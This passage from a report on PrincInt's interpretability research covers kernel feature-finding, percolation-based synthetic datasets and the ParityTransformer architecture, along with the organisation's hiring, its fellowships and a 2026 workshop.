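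The first test used a small network that adds numbers on a clock with 29 hours. Researchers already knew that such networks turn the numbers into waves of different frequencies. The strongest 56 patterns almost completely contained the waves for the two input numbers, scoring 27.5 out of a possible 28 on the first number's waves. The next 56 contained the waves for the sum, scoring 26.5. Random patterns scored about 1.8. The match with the sum improved fastest around the time the network suddenly began to solve problems it hadn't seen in training. Lin suggests a similar signal could show when a larger model acquires a particular feature.

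Lin then used the method on Gemma-3-270M, a small Google language model, to look for 14 grammatical features of the word the model was about to predict, such as whether it was a noun or in the past tense. The test used 1,024 short passages from simple stories. The kernel beat principal component analysis, a standard way to find the main directions in activations, on 13 of the 14 features. Each score is the chance that a pattern ranks a random example with the feature above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The kernel scored 0.994 against 0.964 for nouns and 0.799 against 0.718 for plurals, but it scored lower for the third person, at 0.841 against 0.859.

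The improvements are mostly modest, and Lin didn't compare the kernel with a sparse autoencoder, because there was probably too little text to train one. Lin also didn't test whether changing a pattern would change the model's behaviour. Needing so little text is still an advantage when examples of a behaviour are rare.

### Data with a known hierarchy

Shai had suggested testing interpretability tools on data with a known structure, but most artificial datasets are much simpler than real ones. In *Critical Percolation as a Synthetic Data Model for Interpretability*, Brill and Carlson (2026) make more realistic datasets using percolation theory, which physicists developed to study randomly formed clusters. If each site in an enormous grid is filled at random with probability p, neighbouring filled sites form clusters. At a critical value of p, where an endless cluster can first appear, there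 are clusters of every size, and small ones are by far the most common. The clusters also look much the same at every scale. Brill and Carlson think natural data are similar, with many rare topics and categories inside categories.

They build each cluster by joining points together into larger and larger groups. Every point and every group gets a random value, and a network has to predict the following number for each point:

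y = (sum of the values of the point and all the groups it belongs to) ÷ √(number of values)

For example, if a point has the value 0.3, its pair has −0.2 and the whole cluster has 1.1, the answer is their sum, 1.2, divided by √3, or about 0.69. The groups are like "dog", "mammal" and "animal" for a picture of a spaniel.

On a single cluster of 200,000 points, a small network explained 94% of the variation in the answers, as much as looking up the nearest known point. A linear formula explained only 51%. Linear probes recovered the values of individual groups more accurately from the network's activations than from the raw input. The advantage was smaller for large groups, whose values may already be fairly easy to read from a point's position.

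One of Brill and Carlson's results fits poorly with the idea that networks coarse-grain their input layer by layer. If networks did this, probes should have found small groups more easily in some layers and large groups more easily in others, but there was no such progression. The network had only three main blocks and did not process text, so the result is weak evidence about language models, though it is the kind of check the renormalization programme needs. The dataset also leaves out how parts combine into wholes, which matters a great deal in language.

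### A network designed to be interpretable

A sparse autoencoder might find features in a model's activations that the model doesn't use. To avoid this problem, *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026) builds sparse features into the model itself. In its ParityTransformer, the feed-forward part of each layer can receive only a small number of active features, so whatever it computes must depend on them.

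Each feature needs its own direction in the model's activations, and storing millions of directions for every layer would take too much memory, so Mack and colleagues calculate each direction from the feature's number when they need it. They write the number in binary and assign each coordinate of the direction a set of digits. The coordinate is positive if those digits include an even number of ones, and negative if they include an odd number. Feature 13, for example, is 1101 in binary. A coordinate that uses the first two digits is positive because both are ones, and a coordinate that uses the first, second and fourth is negative because all three are ones. If the sets of digits are chosen well, any two directions are nearly at right angles, so the features interfere little. The model also arranges its features in a hierarchy and evaluates a specific feature only if one of its more general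 "parents" is active, which greatly reduces the search.

The largest version has 1.3 billion parameters. It needed 20 billion tokens of text to perform about as well as an ordinary model trained on 3 billion, and each token took 1.22 times as long, so training used about eight times as much compute. By the same calculation, a smaller version used about fourteen times as much. Mack and colleagues contrast this with another interpretable design, in which most of a model's connections are zero, and which takes an estimated 100 to 1,000 times the compute of ordinary training.

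| Test | Result, compared with an ordinary model and a sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|
| Changing the model's answer by editing features | Fewer edits needed on all three tasks |
| Steering text towards a concept | Higher peak score (about 0.23 against 0.18), with less loss of fluency |
| Detecting known concepts from a few features | Slightly better (0.802 against 0.786 and 0.769 for two types of autoencoder) |
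| Describing features in words, judged automatically | Worse (0.796 against 0.859 and 0.891) |
| Finding poisoned training documents | About as good, but precision was low for both |

The features give researchers better control over the model but are somewhat harder to describe. They also don't cover everything the model does. Mack and colleagues left attention unrestricted because restricting it made the features harder to interpret in early trials, so information can still move between words through attention without passing through the sparse features. Even an eightfold cost is probably too much for a company's largest models unless regulators or customers demand interpretability.

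### Hiring, postdocs and Iliad

In spring 2026, Principles of Intelligence advertised permanent and short-term jobs for research engineers and scientists, to finish papers for the NeurIPS conference. It wanted new methods for reverse-engineering current models, networks that are interpretable by design, and ways to use interpretability during training to get better safety guarantees. Mack's paper is an example of interpretable design. PIRAMID's list of recent work includes nothing on using interpretability during training. Its funders are the UK AI Security Institute, the Long-Term Future Fund and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy).

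The two-year postdocs at the Fields Institute in Toronto cover similar topics. PrincInt listed mean-field theory, renormalization, the geometry of learning and data attribution (tracing a model's behaviour to the training examples responsible). Mentors come from PrincInt and two other Toronto institutes, Vector and Schwartz Reisman.

The residency that PrincInt ran with Iliad has grown into two programmes, both in London. According to Iliad's *Announcing: Iliad Intensive + Iliad Fellowship*, the Intensive is a month-long course on technical alignment, scheduled for April, June and August 2026. The Fellowship, a collaboration with PrincInt, offers three months of mentored research from June to August. Iliad looks for people who could be doing a doctorate in mathematics, theoretical physics or theoretical computer science, but it doesn't require a doctorate. PrincInt also advertised for a research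 manager for both the Iliad and PIBBSS fellowships that summer.

PrincInt's *Statistical Physics for Ambitious Interpretability* describes its second workshop on physics and AI safety, held in April 2026 to involve more academics. Gaia Grosso, for instance, presented a method that particle physicists use to spot rare signals, adapted to detect unusual internal states in language models. Many participants said they were interested in collaborating or changing topic. But the schedule was too full, and many discussions turned into lectures, which the organiser blamed on not having explained people's roles clearly. PrincInt planned to hold the next workshop in Europe or the UK that autumn, with fewer talks.

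PrincInt's researchers already use AI systems that do research, though the organisation doesn't appear to have said whether these systems have changed its plans. Mack and colleagues used a suggestion from Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, to choose the digits that each coordinate checks in the ParityTransformer. This let them prove that every pair of directions is nearly perpendicular, whereas a random choice would have made this only very likely for any given pair. At the workshop, Pierfrancesco Beneventano of MIT presented a team of AI agents that proposes, derives and checks new machine-learning theory.

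### How much biology and social science remains

Little of the in-house research draws on biology, and none of the four studies above uses social science. However, the 2025 call welcomed neuroscientists and biologists who study phase transitions, and neuroscientists attended the 2026 workshop. Nischal Mainali, a former fellow who had applied methods from neuroscience to language models, also commented on Lin's paper and on Brill and Carlson's.

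This narrowing makes it easier for researchers to build on one another's results, because they share the mathematics of statistical physics. It also means that PrincInt now relies on the fellowship for most of its contact with research on the biological and social systems in its original name. For the summer of 2026, the fellowship was still recruiting from neuroscience, evolutionary biology, economics and political theory.
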